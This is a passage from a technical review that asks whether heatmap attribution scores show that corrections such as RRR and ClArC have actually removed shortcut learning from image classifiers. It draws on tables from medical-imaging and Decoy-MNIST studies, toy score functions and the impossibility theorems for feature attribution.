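The share might help in adjusting the strength of a single correction method, even if it can't rank different ones. As Dreyer and colleagues strengthened RR-ClArC's penalty in VGG-16, accuracy on the poisoned pictures rose to a peak and then fell. In their example heatmaps, relevance on the artifact was lowest near that peak. At stronger penalties, the heatmaps for two of the datasets stopped making sense.

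The team also found a case where the heatmap looked right but the correction was poor. They estimated the artifact's direction h in several ways, then inserted the artifact into images to see how the activations changed. In VGG-16, a direction based on the covariance between activations and artifact labels had an average alignment of over 90% with the true change, while directions from ordinary linear classifiers stayed below 60%. Heatmaps of what each direction responds to all highlighted the timestamp, with no visible difference, but the choice of direction had a large effect on how well RR-ClArC worked.

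### Skin, bowel, chest and heart

Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, extended the tests to four medical datasets, with a different planted artifact in each:

- a black circle, like the ones that microscopes leave around a picture, in 20% of melanoma photographs
- a timestamp in 10% of the diseased pictures from bowel and stomach examinations
- extra brightness in 10% of chest X-rays that show an enlarged heart
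- a second of constant signal in half the heart recordings of patients with a thickened left ventricle

They report the share, the accuracy on poisoned data, and a sensitivity measure based on TCAV, the concept test that Adebayo and colleagues showed to their participants. To compute the sensitivity, they take the fraction of images with the artifact whose label score would rise along h, and measure its distance from 0.5. The result ranges from 0 (no consistent effect) to 0.5. The share can't be computed for the brightness dataset because brightness has no location.

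The results for ResNet-50 are below. Reactive p-ClArC applies the edit only to images that meet a condition, such as appearing to contain the artifact.

| Correction | Circle: share | Circle: accuracy | Circle: sensitivity | Timestamp: share | Timestamp: accuracy | Timestamp: sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 28% | 0.17 | 51% | 62% | 0.30 |
| RRR | 53% | 51% | 0.19 | 45% | 82% | 0.30 |
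| RR-ClArC | 42% | 76% | 0.00 | 34% | 96% | 0.07 |
| p-ClArC | 44% | 59% | 0.07 | 18% | 92% | 0.11 |
| Reactive p-ClArC | 42% | 60% | 0.07 | 19% | 92% | 0.11 |

Every correction lowered the share and raised the accuracy, but a larger drop in share did not always come with a larger gain in accuracy. RRR lowered the share on the circle by only 2 points but raised accuracy by 23. RR-ClArC and reactive p-ClArC both had a 42% share on the circle, but their accuracies differed by 16 points. On the timestamp, RR-ClArC had nearly twice the share of p-ClArC but a higher accuracy.

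In VGG-16, by contrast, RRR cut the share on the circle from 45% to 5% and raised accuracy from 25% to 73%, compared with 82% on clean pictures. In the 2023 experiment, RRR had brought the same network design to a share of 12% on the planted text, but accuracy on poisoned pictures was only 32.4%. The comparison is loose because the artifact and some details of the training differed, though both studies used photographs from the same collection. A share of around 10% went with a good correction in one study and a poor correction in the other.

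For the heart recordings, the measure of behaviour is the false positive rate, the fraction of recordings without a thickened ventricle that the network labels as having one when the artifact is present. RRR reduced this rate from 43% to 32%, but the share on the affected second rose from 48% to 57%. The ClArC methods reduced the rate to between 2% and 9%, with shares of 26% to 28%.

Sensitivity to the concept direction is no more reliable a check than the share. In the heart recordings, it rose slightly, from 0.06 to 0.09 or 0.10, for the three corrections that worked best. For the vision transformer, the study instead reports the size of the slope along h, which RR-ClArC reduced to 0.00 for all three planted image artifacts. But accuracy stayed at 42% on pictures with the timestamp and rose only from 27% to 31% on pictures with the circle. The share also hardly changed, staying at 21% for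 the timestamp and falling from 16% to 14% for the circle, so it was the better guide in this case.

RR-ClArC trains the network to have a small slope along h, just as RRR trains it to have small gradients inside the mask. It makes sense that each correction can reduce the quantity it penalises without a matching improvement in the network's behaviour.

The black circle raises another problem with the mask. Pahde and colleagues tried to locate the circle in VGG-16 and ResNet-50 with their probe method for making masks, but the method highlighted only the circle's border. The overlap (IoU) with the full mask was therefore at most 0.16, compared with up to 0.68 for the timestamp.

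This affects the share less than the IoU, but even these probes, which served only to detect the circle, had just 32 to 55% of their relevance inside the mask, depending on the network and layer. The uncorrected ResNet-50's 55% may therefore be about as high as the share can get for this artifact. A reader who expects full reliance to produce a share near 100% would underestimate the model's reliance.

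### Corrections with very few counterexamples

The researchers who ran these experiments had thousands of images and had designed most of the corrections they tested. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, reimplemented p-ClArC and RR-ClArC and tested them under harder conditions. Most of their tests used 800 training and 200 validation images, with an unwanted feature that almost always appeared with one label. The groups that broke this pattern had eight training images and two validation images each.

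The tests measured accuracy separately for each of the four combinations of label and unwanted feature, then averaged the four results. With correct information about which images had the feature, p-ClArC improved this average in all nine tests and RR-ClArC in eight. RR-ClArC beat p-ClArC in eight of the nine, which agrees with the earlier results.

The improvements often left much of the problem in place. In one test, faces had a watermark that was usually bold if the person was smiling and faint if not. RR-ClArC raised average accuracy from 51.3% to 68.7%, but accuracy in the worst group was still only 32.6%. *Counterfactual knowledge distillation* was the best method in six of the nine tests. It edits training images until the model's answer changes, has a teacher check whether the right answer changed too, and adds the misleading edits to the training set with their correct labels. The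 study's teacher was a model trained on balanced data, which is a considerable advantage.

When Delzer and Bender had to identify the images with the unwanted feature by clustering heatmaps, they couldn't get usable labels for four of the nine datasets. On the other five, results were usually worse than with the true labels, but for one dataset of coloured squares, RR-ClArC's average rose from 79.6% with the true labels to 86.8% with the noisier ones. They attribute such swings to the tiny validation groups. With two images, a group's accuracy can only be 0, 50 or 100%, which is a poor basis for choosing between models.

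### How often the share and the behaviour agree

A developer in that position might choose the correction with the lowest share, since images with the artifact are plentiful even when counterexamples are scarce. The three studies that report shares, two led by Pahde and one by Dreyer, give some idea of how well this would work. Together they contain 96 comparisons between a corrected network and its uncorrected version, counting only the RRR runs with exact masks in the 2025 study.

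In 78 of the 96, the share fell and performance on poisoned data rose. (Performance here means the F1 score in the 2023 skin and bone tests, the false positive rate for the heart recordings, and accuracy elsewhere.) That is 81%, which sounds like strong agreement. But most of these corrections worked to some degree, whatever the heatmap showed:

| Change in share | Comparisons | Performance on poisoned data rose |
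|---|---|---|
| Fell | 83 | 78 (94%) |
| Rose or stayed the same | 13 | 10 (77%) |

We would already expect a published correction to have helped somewhat, and a falling share therefore gives only slightly more evidence that it did. These counts treat a change of 0.1 points the same as a change of 50, so they don't show how much reliance remains.

Choosing between corrections is a harder test of the share. The studies contain 25 combinations of network and artifact, each with three or four corrections. In 12 of them, the correction with the lowest share performed best on poisoned data. In two more, the best correction tied with a worse one for the lowest share, and in the other 11, a correction with a higher share did better. Picking at random would find the best correction between a quarter and a third of the time, so the share is somewhat informative, but relying on it would mean choosing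 a worse correction in almost half the cases.

The comparisons aren't independent, because all three studies come from overlapping teams in Berlin, use mostly the same few corrections and measure the share with LRP. The teams tuned the strength of their penalties for performance on validation images. A developer who instead strengthens a penalty until the share looks low enough would be selecting for a low share, and could easily end up with a network like the corrected VGG-16, which puts 12% of its relevance on the text but gets two-thirds of its answers wrong when the text appears.

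## Can a model still use an artifact that its heatmap ignores?

The heatmaps for that VGG-16 network still gave some warning, because the share was not zero. In other cases, the share can fall to exactly zero while the artifact changes the output as much as before.

### Flat at both ends

Suppose a model's score depends on two numbers. One is the strength s of the real evidence, and the other is the strength a of the artifact, which is 0 when the artifact is absent and 1 when it is fully visible:

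f = s + 3a² − 2a³

If s is 1, the score is 1 without the artifact and 2 with it, so the insertion test gives Δ = 1. But the slope with respect to a is 6a − 6a², which is zero at a = 1. These are the attributions when s and a are both 1:

| Method | Score of s | Score of a | Share of a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Gradient times input | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Integrated gradients, baseline s = 0, a = 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
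| Integrated gradients, baseline s = 0, a = 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Occlusion, replacing each input with 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |

The fourth row corresponds to a white tag and a white baseline.

A score that levels off at full brightness causes the same problem for gradients, but here the slope is also zero when the artifact is absent. It rises to 1.5 at a = 0.5 and then falls again. If every training image has either the full artifact or none, the gradients on those images show no dependence on the artifact, so RRR would have nothing to penalise. A network trained with RRR can therefore keep the penalty low either by not using the artifact or by making its score flat around the training images while keeping the difference in score between images with and without the artifact.

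A slope of zero guarantees a small effect only if the slope can't change quickly. If it changes by at most β per unit of distance, then moving the artifact's pixels by a distance d changes the output by at most βd²/2. In the example, β is 6 and d is 1, so the output can change by at most 3, and it actually changes by 1. If a ruler covers 2,000 pixels and replacing it with skin changes each pixel by 0.5, d² is 500. To guarantee that the output changes by less than 0.1, β would have to be below 0.0004.

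Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) proved a related result for tabular data in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* They call an explanation informative if it narrows down what the model could predict for other inputs. A single gradient is uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, because changing the function in a tiny area around one input can change the gradient there without changing the predictions for any finite set of other inputs. The gradient becomes informative once there is a limit on how fast it can change. Even then, it may only restrict the predictions for inputs very close to the original, and an image with its ruler removed is usually not that close.

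### What a gradient penalty leaves behind

Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) showed in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* that a model trained with gradient penalties can still use an artifact that its heatmap ignores. Their theorem concerns a Gaussian process, a statistical method for fitting curves whose smoothness the researcher controls, with two inputs, one of which is the artifact. They require the slope along the artifact to be exactly zero at every training point. The output can still change when the artifact does, and the theorem gives a lower limit for this change. The limit grows with the change in the artifact. The way to make it small is to make the whole function very smooth, which also makes the model less able to respond to the real evidence.

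The proof uses approximations and doesn't cover deep networks, so Heo and colleagues also trained a small network on points in a plane. Only a point's horizontal position was supposed to matter, so the ideal boundary between the two labels was a vertical line. With a gradient penalty, the boundary was vertical at each training point but curved overall. Adding a strong penalty on the size of the network's weights straightened it. Another method, IBP-Ex, trains the network to give the right answer for every value of the artifact within a chosen range. It produced a nearly vertical boundary without the weight penalty.

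They then built a harder version of Decoy-MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with planted artifacts. Half of each picture shows the digit, and the other half has a colour that indicates the label during training. The halves swap places at random. In the test pictures, the colour matches a different label, chosen at random. PGD-Ex, in the table, resembles IBP-Ex but searches for the most harmful change to the artifact instead of covering the whole range of changes.

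| Training | Average accuracy | Accuracy on the worst digit |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 15.1% | 10.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 72.5% | 46.2% |
| Integrated-gradients penalty | 26.7% | 17.6% |
| PGD-Ex | 67.6% | 51.4% |
| IBP-Ex | 68.1% | 47.6% |
| PGD-Ex and gradient penalty | 96.9% | 95.8% |
| IBP-Ex and gradient penalty | 96.9% | 95.0% |

The gradient penalty helped a lot, but the network still misclassified more than half the pictures of the worst digit. Varying the artifact worked about as well, and combining the two nearly solved the problem. Heo and colleagues explain that varying the artifact becomes less effective when the artifact covers many pixels, because the most harmful change is hard to find. The gradient penalty makes up for this.

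Penalising integrated gradients did much worse than penalising the plain gradient, even though integrated gradients with a zero baseline would have detected the artifact in f = s + 3a² − 2a³. So an attribution method that detects an artifact better is not necessarily better to train on.

An artifact that covers half the picture is unusually large. On the original Decoy-MNIST, where the artifact is much smaller, earlier work had found all the methods about equally good, so Heo and colleagues made a harder version. A gradient penalty may be enough for a small tag.

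In *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025) vary the artifact's pixels within a range and penalise the largest gradient they find, instead of the gradient at the training image alone. In the example, this would find the slope of 1.5 at a = 0.5. Finding the true maximum is impractical for a deep network, so they approximate it, for instance by trying random changes. Accuracy was about 6 percentage points higher on average than with the best earlier methods.

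### When attribution elsewhere grows

Suppose a heatmap assigns an attribution of 2 to the artifact and 2 to everything else, so the artifact's share is 50%. After a correction, the artifact still has 2 but everything else has 18. The artifact's share falls to 10%, although it adds as much to the score as before.

The extra attribution need not come from better evidence. Suppose the original model is f = 2a + 2s and the corrected one is

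f = 2a + 2s + 8b₁ − 8b₂

where b₁ and b₂ are the brightness of two neighbouring background pixels. If all four inputs are 1, gradient times input gives scores of 2, 2, 8 and −8, and their absolute values add up to 20. But the last two terms cancel whenever the two pixels are equally bright, so both models give the same output on such pictures. The share fell from 50% to 10%, and nothing else changed.

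If the corrected model is f = 2a + 18s instead, the share is also 10%, so it doesn't distinguish the two corrected models, even though this correction does some good. The artifact still adds 2 to the score, but it overturns fewer answers because the real evidence now usually outweighs it. A ruler could still decide the answer in a picture with a faint mole, where s is small.

The original RRR penalty depends only on gradients inside the mask, so it doesn't reward larger gradients elsewhere. Pahde and colleagues used a version that divides by the gradient over the whole image, so training can reduce the penalty by increasing the gradient outside the mask.

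Heo and colleagues measured the gradients in their Decoy-MNIST networks both ways:

| Training | Gradient on the colour half | Divided by the gradient on the digit half | Accuracy on the worst digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | 0.0023 | 0.26 | 46.2% |
| IBP-Ex | 6.7 | 0.05 | 47.6% |

By the absolute measure, the gradient penalty almost eliminated the artifact and IBP-Ex did badly, but IBP-Ex did better by the relative measure. The two networks had nearly the same accuracy, and both still made many mistakes. Heo and colleagues think the gradient penalty weakened the network's response to both the digit and the colour, while IBP-Ex strengthened the response to the digit without fully suppressing the response to the colour.

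The ratios correspond to artifact shares of about 21% and 5%, using the length of the gradient instead of the sum of its absolute values. The colour covers half the picture, so an even spread would give it a share of 50%, about ten times the lower figure. The network with the 5% share still misclassified almost a third of the test pictures.

### Artifacts without an outline

Dreyer and colleagues also added brightness to X-rays of children's hands, as an artifact with no region to mask. A network can measure brightness anywhere in the image, including on the bones it is supposed to examine, so its heatmap may look right even if the network relies on the brightness.

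*Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026) compared an artifact that has no specific location with ones that do. The images were small pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds, and the artifact was a coloured square in the corner, a background correlated with the label, or a colour cast over the whole picture. A correct model's heatmap should highlight the clothing. But a model that relies on the colour cast can detect it in the clothing, so an ideal heatmap wouldn't distinguish between the two models.

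Their most effective correction also trained the network on images of the clothing alone. It clearly helped against the corner square and backgrounds that strongly predicted the label. The gains against the colour cast were smaller and less consistent, because the cast also affects the clothing.

An artifact with a clear outline can cause a similar problem if other parts of the image carry the same information. In the chest X-rays studied by Zech and colleagues, many parts of the image were each enough to identify the hospital. A correction could stop the network from using the metal token and reduce the token's share of the heatmap to zero, but the network could still take the same shortcut by inferring the hospital from the rest of the image.

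### A better heatmap with worse predictions

In *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) tested whether corrections that improve a heatmap also improve predictions. They trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays taken either front to back or back to front. In the training set, 90% of the pneumonia cases came from one direction, and in the test set most came from the other. A network that uses the direction as a sign of pneumonia therefore has a test AUC below 0.5, which is worse than guessing.

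Doctors had drawn boxes around the signs of pneumonia. The corrections used these boxes in different ways:

- **Masked training** shuffles the pixels outside the boxes during training.
- **ActDiff** shows the network both the original picture and a shuffled version, and penalises differences between its internal activations for the two.
- **Adversarial training** also uses both versions, and trains the network so that a second network can't tell from its activations which version it saw.
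- **GradMask** and **RRR** penalise gradients outside the boxes.

The team graded the heatmaps by selecting the highest-scoring pixels, the same number as the boxes contained, and calculating their overlap (IoU) with the boxes. The figures are averages over ten networks.

| Training | AUC | Overlap, input gradient | Overlap, integrated gradients | Overlap, occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
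| Masked | 0.56 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| ActDiff | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Adversarial | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| GradMask | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| RRR | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.08 |

ActDiff raised the AUC from 0.20 to 0.68, but under all three attribution methods its heatmaps overlapped less with the doctors' boxes than the uncorrected network's did. GradMask had the best heatmaps overall, so anyone choosing between these corrections by their heatmaps would have picked it, even though its AUC of 0.49 was no better than guessing.

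A second test used X-rays from two hospital systems to detect an enlarged heart, with a circular mask that excluded the edges. ActDiff raised the overlap for the input gradient from 0.40 to 0.62, but the AUC only rose from 0.70 to 0.73. A standard network reached 0.93 when the data had no link between hospital and disease. The heatmaps therefore moved towards the approved region, but most of the loss in performance remained.

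These results don't directly measure the artifact share. The team measured overlap with the region that experts considered relevant, and attribution outside that region isn't necessarily on the artifact. The artifact was also partly inside that region, because the direction of the X-ray changes the appearance of the lungs, shoulders and torso. Viviano and colleagues acknowledge that their corrections can't remove misleading features there. ActDiff also lowered the pneumonia AUC from 0.76 to 0.60 when the direction did not predict the disease.

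Heatmaps and predictions agreed when the artifact had its own place in the picture. In an artificial task, networks had to distinguish pictures with one cross from pictures with two, and a small box in one of the bottom corners indicated the answer during training. Networks whose heatmaps overlapped more with the crosses generally had a higher AUC on test pictures where the box was misleading. The share is therefore probably a better measure of reliance on a corner tag than on a scanner's signature.

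### Scores that training has targeted

If a correction trains a network to have a low share, a low share afterwards mostly confirms that the training met its target. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (2022) shows how much this can matter by comparing six corrections on small pictures of clothing with a planted square that predicted the label in training but not in the test.

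One method is a variant of RRR that penalises Grad-CAM scores on the square instead of the input gradient. RBR penalises a score based on influence functions, which estimate how training examples affect a prediction. HINT rewards Grad-CAM scores on the clothing instead of penalising them on the square. The counterexample method adds altered pictures to the training set and has no penalty. The heatmap columns show how strongly each heatmap highlights the square. All figures are percentages.

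| Correction | Input gradient | Grad-CAM | LIME | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0 | 34.8 | 57.6 | 58.3 |
| RRR | 0.0 | 24.2 | 27.4 | 89.4 |
| RRR with Grad-CAM | 2.1 | 4.6 | 38.1 | 78.6 |
| RBR | 6.0 | 16.0 | 34.9 | 87.6 |
| CDEP | 15.9 | 39.1 | 40.2 | 76.7 |
| HINT | 29.4 | 27.8 | 51.4 | 58.2 |
| Counterexamples | 8.1 | 24.4 | 31.1 | 87.7 |

A network trained on pictures without the square reached 89.1%, so RRR recovered essentially all the lost accuracy. But the square disappeared from its heatmaps far less completely than the input gradient's 0.0% suggests, since Grad-CAM still gave 24.2% and LIME 27.4%. The Grad-CAM version of RRR had by far the lowest Grad-CAM score, but three other corrections had better accuracy. HINT reduced the Grad-CAM score from 34.8% to 27.8% without improving accuracy. The typology describes this as overfitting to the attribution method used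 in training.

Dembinsky and colleagues found a similar gap. Penalties on the heatmap raised the share of attribution on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Training on the clothing alone raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points. The team tuned each correction's strength for the best accuracy on pictures with randomly assigned artifacts, so the comparison is fair to the penalties.

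These teams wanted to remove the shortcut, but someone with other motives can also train a model to show harmless heatmaps without changing its predictions. If a developer reports a low share of attribution on the artifact and benefits from that result, it needs support from other evidence.

### What the impossibility theorems assume

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that some attribution methods can't guarantee a correct answer about whether a model is sensitive to a feature. Its main theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to f(x) − f(x′). It is linear if, when a model just adds up separate functions of each input, an input's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

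The difficulty arises even in a model f that takes a single pixel as input. Suppose the pixel's brightness is 0.7 when it shows a ruler and 0.5 when it shows skin, and the baseline is black, or 0. By completeness, the pixel's score when it shows the ruler is f(0.7) − f(0).

| Model | f(0), black | f(0.5), skin | f(0.7), ruler | Attribution | Effect of replacing skin with ruler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
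| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Model A relies on the ruler, but the ruler gets no attribution. Model B gives the same output for ruler and skin, yet its attribution for the ruler is 1. The scores depend on how the models respond to black, which is unrelated to whether they rely on the ruler.

The theorem generalises this. Suppose somebody sees only the attributions and has to decide whether the output changes as a feature varies within some range around its current value. Call the probability of correctly flagging a sensitive model the sensitivity, and the probability of correctly clearing an insensitive one the specificity, in each case for the model that is hardest to judge. Then

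specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A rule that flags every sensitive model at least 90% of the time must therefore also flag some insensitive model at least 90% of the time. A coin weighted to flag any model 90% of the time does equally well. Bilodeau and colleagues apply this result to whether a model is sensitive to the pixels of a watermark on an X-ray.

The theorem has two main assumptions. The baseline must have values outside the range in question, as black does here. The set of possible models must also be rich enough to combine any chosen behaviour inside the range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Large enough ReLU networks satisfy this.

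The result rules out a guarantee in the worst case, but trained networks are not a random sample of everything a network could compute, so their heatmaps may still carry information. The result also does not directly cover LRP-ε, which is not exactly complete. It is consistent with the fact that integrated gradients attributions sum to the insertion test's Δ when the baseline is the same photograph without the ruler, which is the picture the researcher wants to compare with.

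Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of several datasets and changed one feature at a time to see how the networks behaved. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the tests. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did no better on three datasets of small images, though they sometimes did well on tabular data. But the image tests involved single pixels. Summing the scores over a ruler's 2,000 pixels might be more informative, because errors in individual scores could partly cancel.

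They proved that the plain gradient gives the right answer for very small changes to a feature. Removing a ruler is a larger change, so this guarantee is of little use here.

Their alternative is to change the feature many times and run the model each time. If the output can't change faster than the input, five random trials are enough to detect with 92% probability that a 5% change in one pixel can move the output by 1%. For ten pixels together, they calculate that about 20,000 trials give a probability above 90%. The number rises because the trials have to cover every combination of pixel values, which isn't necessary for testing only what happens when a particular ruler appears.

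### When a falling share is evidence

A fall in the share is more convincing under an attribution method that the correction did not target. In the experiment with clothing and planted squares, no penalty or reward used LIME. LIME scores ranked the six corrections in the same order as test accuracy, from RRR (highest) to HINT (lowest). Grad-CAM, which two of the corrections used in training, ranked them quite differently.

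This result comes from only one dataset, and RBR and the counterexample method had nearly equal accuracies. In a version with handwritten digits, the LIME ranking matched less well, but the accuracies of all six corrections were within 2.5 points of each other, so there was little difference to rank. Still, the result is hard to explain if heatmaps contain no information about what a correction did.

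Agreement between attribution methods adds little evidence if the methods fail in the same cases. The input gradient and gradient times input both gave the artifact zero in f = s + 3a² − 2a³, so using both would have provided no more evidence than using one. Occlusion would have found the artifact there, but it misses a tag beside a horse if either one alone is enough for the classifier. A better check combines a gradient method with one that removes parts of the picture, tries more than one baseline, and reports the artifact's attribution before dividing it by the total.

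A drop in the heatmap score also has to be checked against the model's behaviour. The typology also tested the corrections on photographs of skin lesions with coloured patches. The Grad-CAM version of RRR reduced the heatmap share on the patches from 33.2% to 11.9% with the input gradient, from 35.2% to 0.9% with Grad-CAM and from 63.6% to 34.7% with LIME, but accuracy stayed at 88.4%. The typology still takes the lower scores as a sign that the corrections were useful. That may be right, since the input gradient and LIME had played no part in this correction. But heatmaps of a network corrected with ordinary RRR also highlighted the dark corners of some photographs, a possible second artifact that the researchers had not known about. A network can switch from using the patches to using the corners, and the share on the patches would then fall because the network had stopped using them, but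 its predictions would be no better.

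## Which tests show whether the artifact is still used?

The most direct check on a corrected model is to add or remove the artifact and compare the outputs. If a sound test of this kind finds an effect, the model still uses the artifact, even if the artifact share is low. But an edit can change more than the artifact, and the choice of test images can hide a real effect.

### When the real evidence hides the artifact

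Suppose a model's score is the larger of two numbers,

f = max(s, a)

where s is the strength of the real evidence and a is 1 if the artifact is present and 0 if it is absent.

| Real evidence s | Score without artifact | Score with artifact | Effect of artifact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose a model labels a picture "malignant" if it shows either an obvious melanoma or a ruler. Removing the ruler from a picture of an obvious melanoma doesn't change the score, so a researcher who tried only this edit would conclude that the model ignores rulers. But adding a ruler to a picture of a harmless mole raises the score from 0 to 1. If 80% of the test pictures show obvious melanomas and the rest show harmless moles, the ruler's average effect is 0.2, even though a ruler alone is enough for the model to diagnose cancer.

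Removal tests are especially prone to this error, because most pictures that contain the artifact also have the label associated with it and therefore contain real evidence. Correcting the model can make the problem worse. Suppose the original model was max(0.6s, a) and the corrected one is max(s, a). At s = 1, the effect of removing the ruler falls from 0.4 to 0, which looks as if the correction fully worked. But at s = 0, inserting the ruler still raises the score from 0 to 1.

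A second artifact can hide the first in the same way. If dark corners (b) are also enough for a high score, the model computes max(s, a, b), and a harmless mole with both a ruler and dark corners scores 1. Removing either artifact alone leaves the score at 1, and removing both lowers it to 0. An insertion test therefore needs pictures that have other labels and contain no other known artifact.

### What the edit adds

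Removing part of a picture means putting something else there. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) point out in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* that blacking out pixels can bias the test that depends on it. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) reproduces an example from their work in which a network classified a picture of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle after they removed random regions, apparently because of the pattern of blanks. A vision transformer either kept its original answer or gave one that suited the visible parts. If a diagnosis changes when a black rectangle replaces a ruler, the rectangle itself may have caused the change.

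Pasting has similar problems. A pasted ruler can have a hard border or the wrong lighting, or cover part of the mole. These flaws can cause a false alarm, or a miss if the model detects real rulers by some detail that the pasted one lacks.

As a control for false alarms, the researcher pastes a neutral patch, such as plain skin from another photograph, of the same size and in the same position as the ruler, and counts how many predictions change. If the ruler changes many more predictions than the patch does, neither the border nor the covered skin can explain the difference.

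Inpainting software fills a region of an image with new content to match its surroundings, which can make the edit less noticeable. In *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021) used inpainting on skin photographs, some of which contained colour calibration charts. Inserting charts into all the images largely removed the shortcut, according to the editorial *Special Issue on “Advances in Skin Lesion Image Analysis”*.

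### Accuracy on poisoned and rare images

Accuracy on a poisoned test set also depends on which labels the set contains. Suppose a network calls every mole pictured with a ruler malignant, and half the moles in the test set are malignant. Its accuracy is 50%, the average of 100% on the malignant moles and 0% on the benign ones. Accuracy on the labels that did not appear with the artifact in training is more informative.

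Accuracy also doesn't measure changes that leave the top label the same. If a ruler lowers the probability of the correct label from 0.95 to 0.55 in a two-label task, accuracy does not change. The average change in probability would show the effect.

*Worst-group accuracy* is the lowest accuracy for any combination of label and artifact. It uses real pictures, so it requires no editing. If the model uses a ruler as a sign of cancer, it should do badly on benign moles with rulers and malignant moles without them.

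But the groups can differ in other ways. Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, give the example of X-rays in which pacemakers usually appear with text markers, so accuracy can't show which of the two the model uses. One group may also be harder to diagnose. A reference model trained on balanced data can reveal this, since it should also be less accurate on that group. And the groups that matter most are often too small for a precise estimate.

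### Adding noise to one region

Another test adds random noise to part of the picture and measures how much accuracy falls. Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022), in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, compared 42 networks this way. They marked the parts of ImageNet pictures that belong to the labelled object, using activation maps from a network whose features human raters had judged. *Core accuracy*, C, is a network's accuracy with noise everywhere except on the object. *Spurious accuracy*, S, is its accuracy with noise on the object only.

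The difference C − S is hard to compare between networks, because a network that tolerates noise well will have a high C and a high S whatever it relies on. The team therefore divided the difference by its largest possible value for a network with the same average accuracy, m = (C + S)/2. This gives the *relative core sensitivity*:

RCS = (C − S) / (2 × min(m, 1 − m))

Suppose one network has C = 0.70 and S = 0.50. The largest possible difference at its average of 0.60 is 0.80, so its difference of 0.20 gives an RCS of 0.25. Another network has C = 0.95 and S = 0.85. Its difference is only 0.10, but the largest possible difference at its average of 0.90 is 0.20, so its RCS is 0.50.

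Convolutional networks averaged 0.41 and transformers 0.23, which suggests the transformers relied more on the surroundings. Ordinary accuracy did not reveal such differences. EfficientNet-B4 and Inception-V4 were within 0.4 percentage points of each other on clean pictures, but their core accuracies differed by 9.2 points.

Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, applied the same formula to about 26,000 photographs with outlines drawn by people, and called the result *relative foreground sensitivity*. Across seven noise levels, the value rose with noise for transformers but stayed roughly constant for ResNets. So testing at a single noise level, as Singla and colleagues did, may not rank network designs reliably.

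This study also compared the noise test with Grad-CAM heatmaps. The heatmaps' average overlap (IoU) with the objects was similar across models, even though the models' sensitivity to noise differed greatly, so the heatmaps alone would not have revealed those differences.

For a known artifact, a researcher could add the noise inside the artifact mask. Singla and colleagues reason that noise in a region the model does not use should have no effect. But noise also adds new content, and a model that did not use the original background might still change its predictions when that background is speckled. The test can also miss an artifact that the model does use, because moderate noise leaves the picture recognisable. A ruler with bold black markings would remain readable, so a model could keep using it without any drop in accuracy. Noise is therefore a better test of whether a model depends on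 fine detail than of whether it uses a conspicuous object.

### Generating the missing picture

A pacemaker is much harder to paste convincingly into an image than a coloured sticker. Weng and colleagues generate the edited picture with a diffusion model, which learns to turn noise into realistic images step by step. They add some noise to the original X-ray, and the model then removes it. A second classifier, trained to recognise pacemakers, steers each step toward a picture with or without one. The method also compares the partly denoised picture with the original and restores the areas that have hardly changed, which keeps the edit local.

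The networks in this test were trained with different amounts of bias. The artifact was in 100%, 75% or 50% of the training images with the label, and the 50% set was balanced. The table gives the average change in the predicted probability of the label, followed by the average size of the change regardless of direction.

| Artifact and label | Training images with artifact | Artifact removed | Artifact added | Size of change |
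|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacemaker, enlarged heart | 100% | −0.40 | +0.26 | 0.36 |
| | 75% | −0.14 | +0.03 | 0.15 |
| | 50% | +0.01 | +0.02 | 0.12 |
| Chest drain, collapsed lung | 100% | −0.04 | +0.22 | 0.13 |
| | 75% | −0.01 | +0.10 | 0.07 |
| | 50% | +0.01 | +0.02 | 0.03 |
| Ruler, malignant mole | 100% | −0.15 | +0.20 | 0.19 |
| | 75% | −0.01 | +0.09 | 0.10 |
| | 50% | +0.04 | +0.03 | 0.09 |

The effects grew with the bias, as they should if the edits measure reliance. But neither adding nor removing the artifact was enough of a test alone. In the 75% networks, removing a chest drain or a ruler changed the average probability by only 0.01, while adding one raised it by about 0.1. For pacemakers, removal had the larger effect. Real evidence may have hidden some of the effects of removal, or the generator may have been better at one kind of edit than the other.

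The size of the change is also hard to interpret without its direction. Editing pacemakers changed the balanced network's predictions by 0.12 on average, almost as much as the 0.15 for the 75% network, but the balanced network's increases and decreases nearly cancelled. Some of that 0.12 probably came from accidental changes elsewhere in the picture. A balanced reference model shows how large a change to expect from editing alone.

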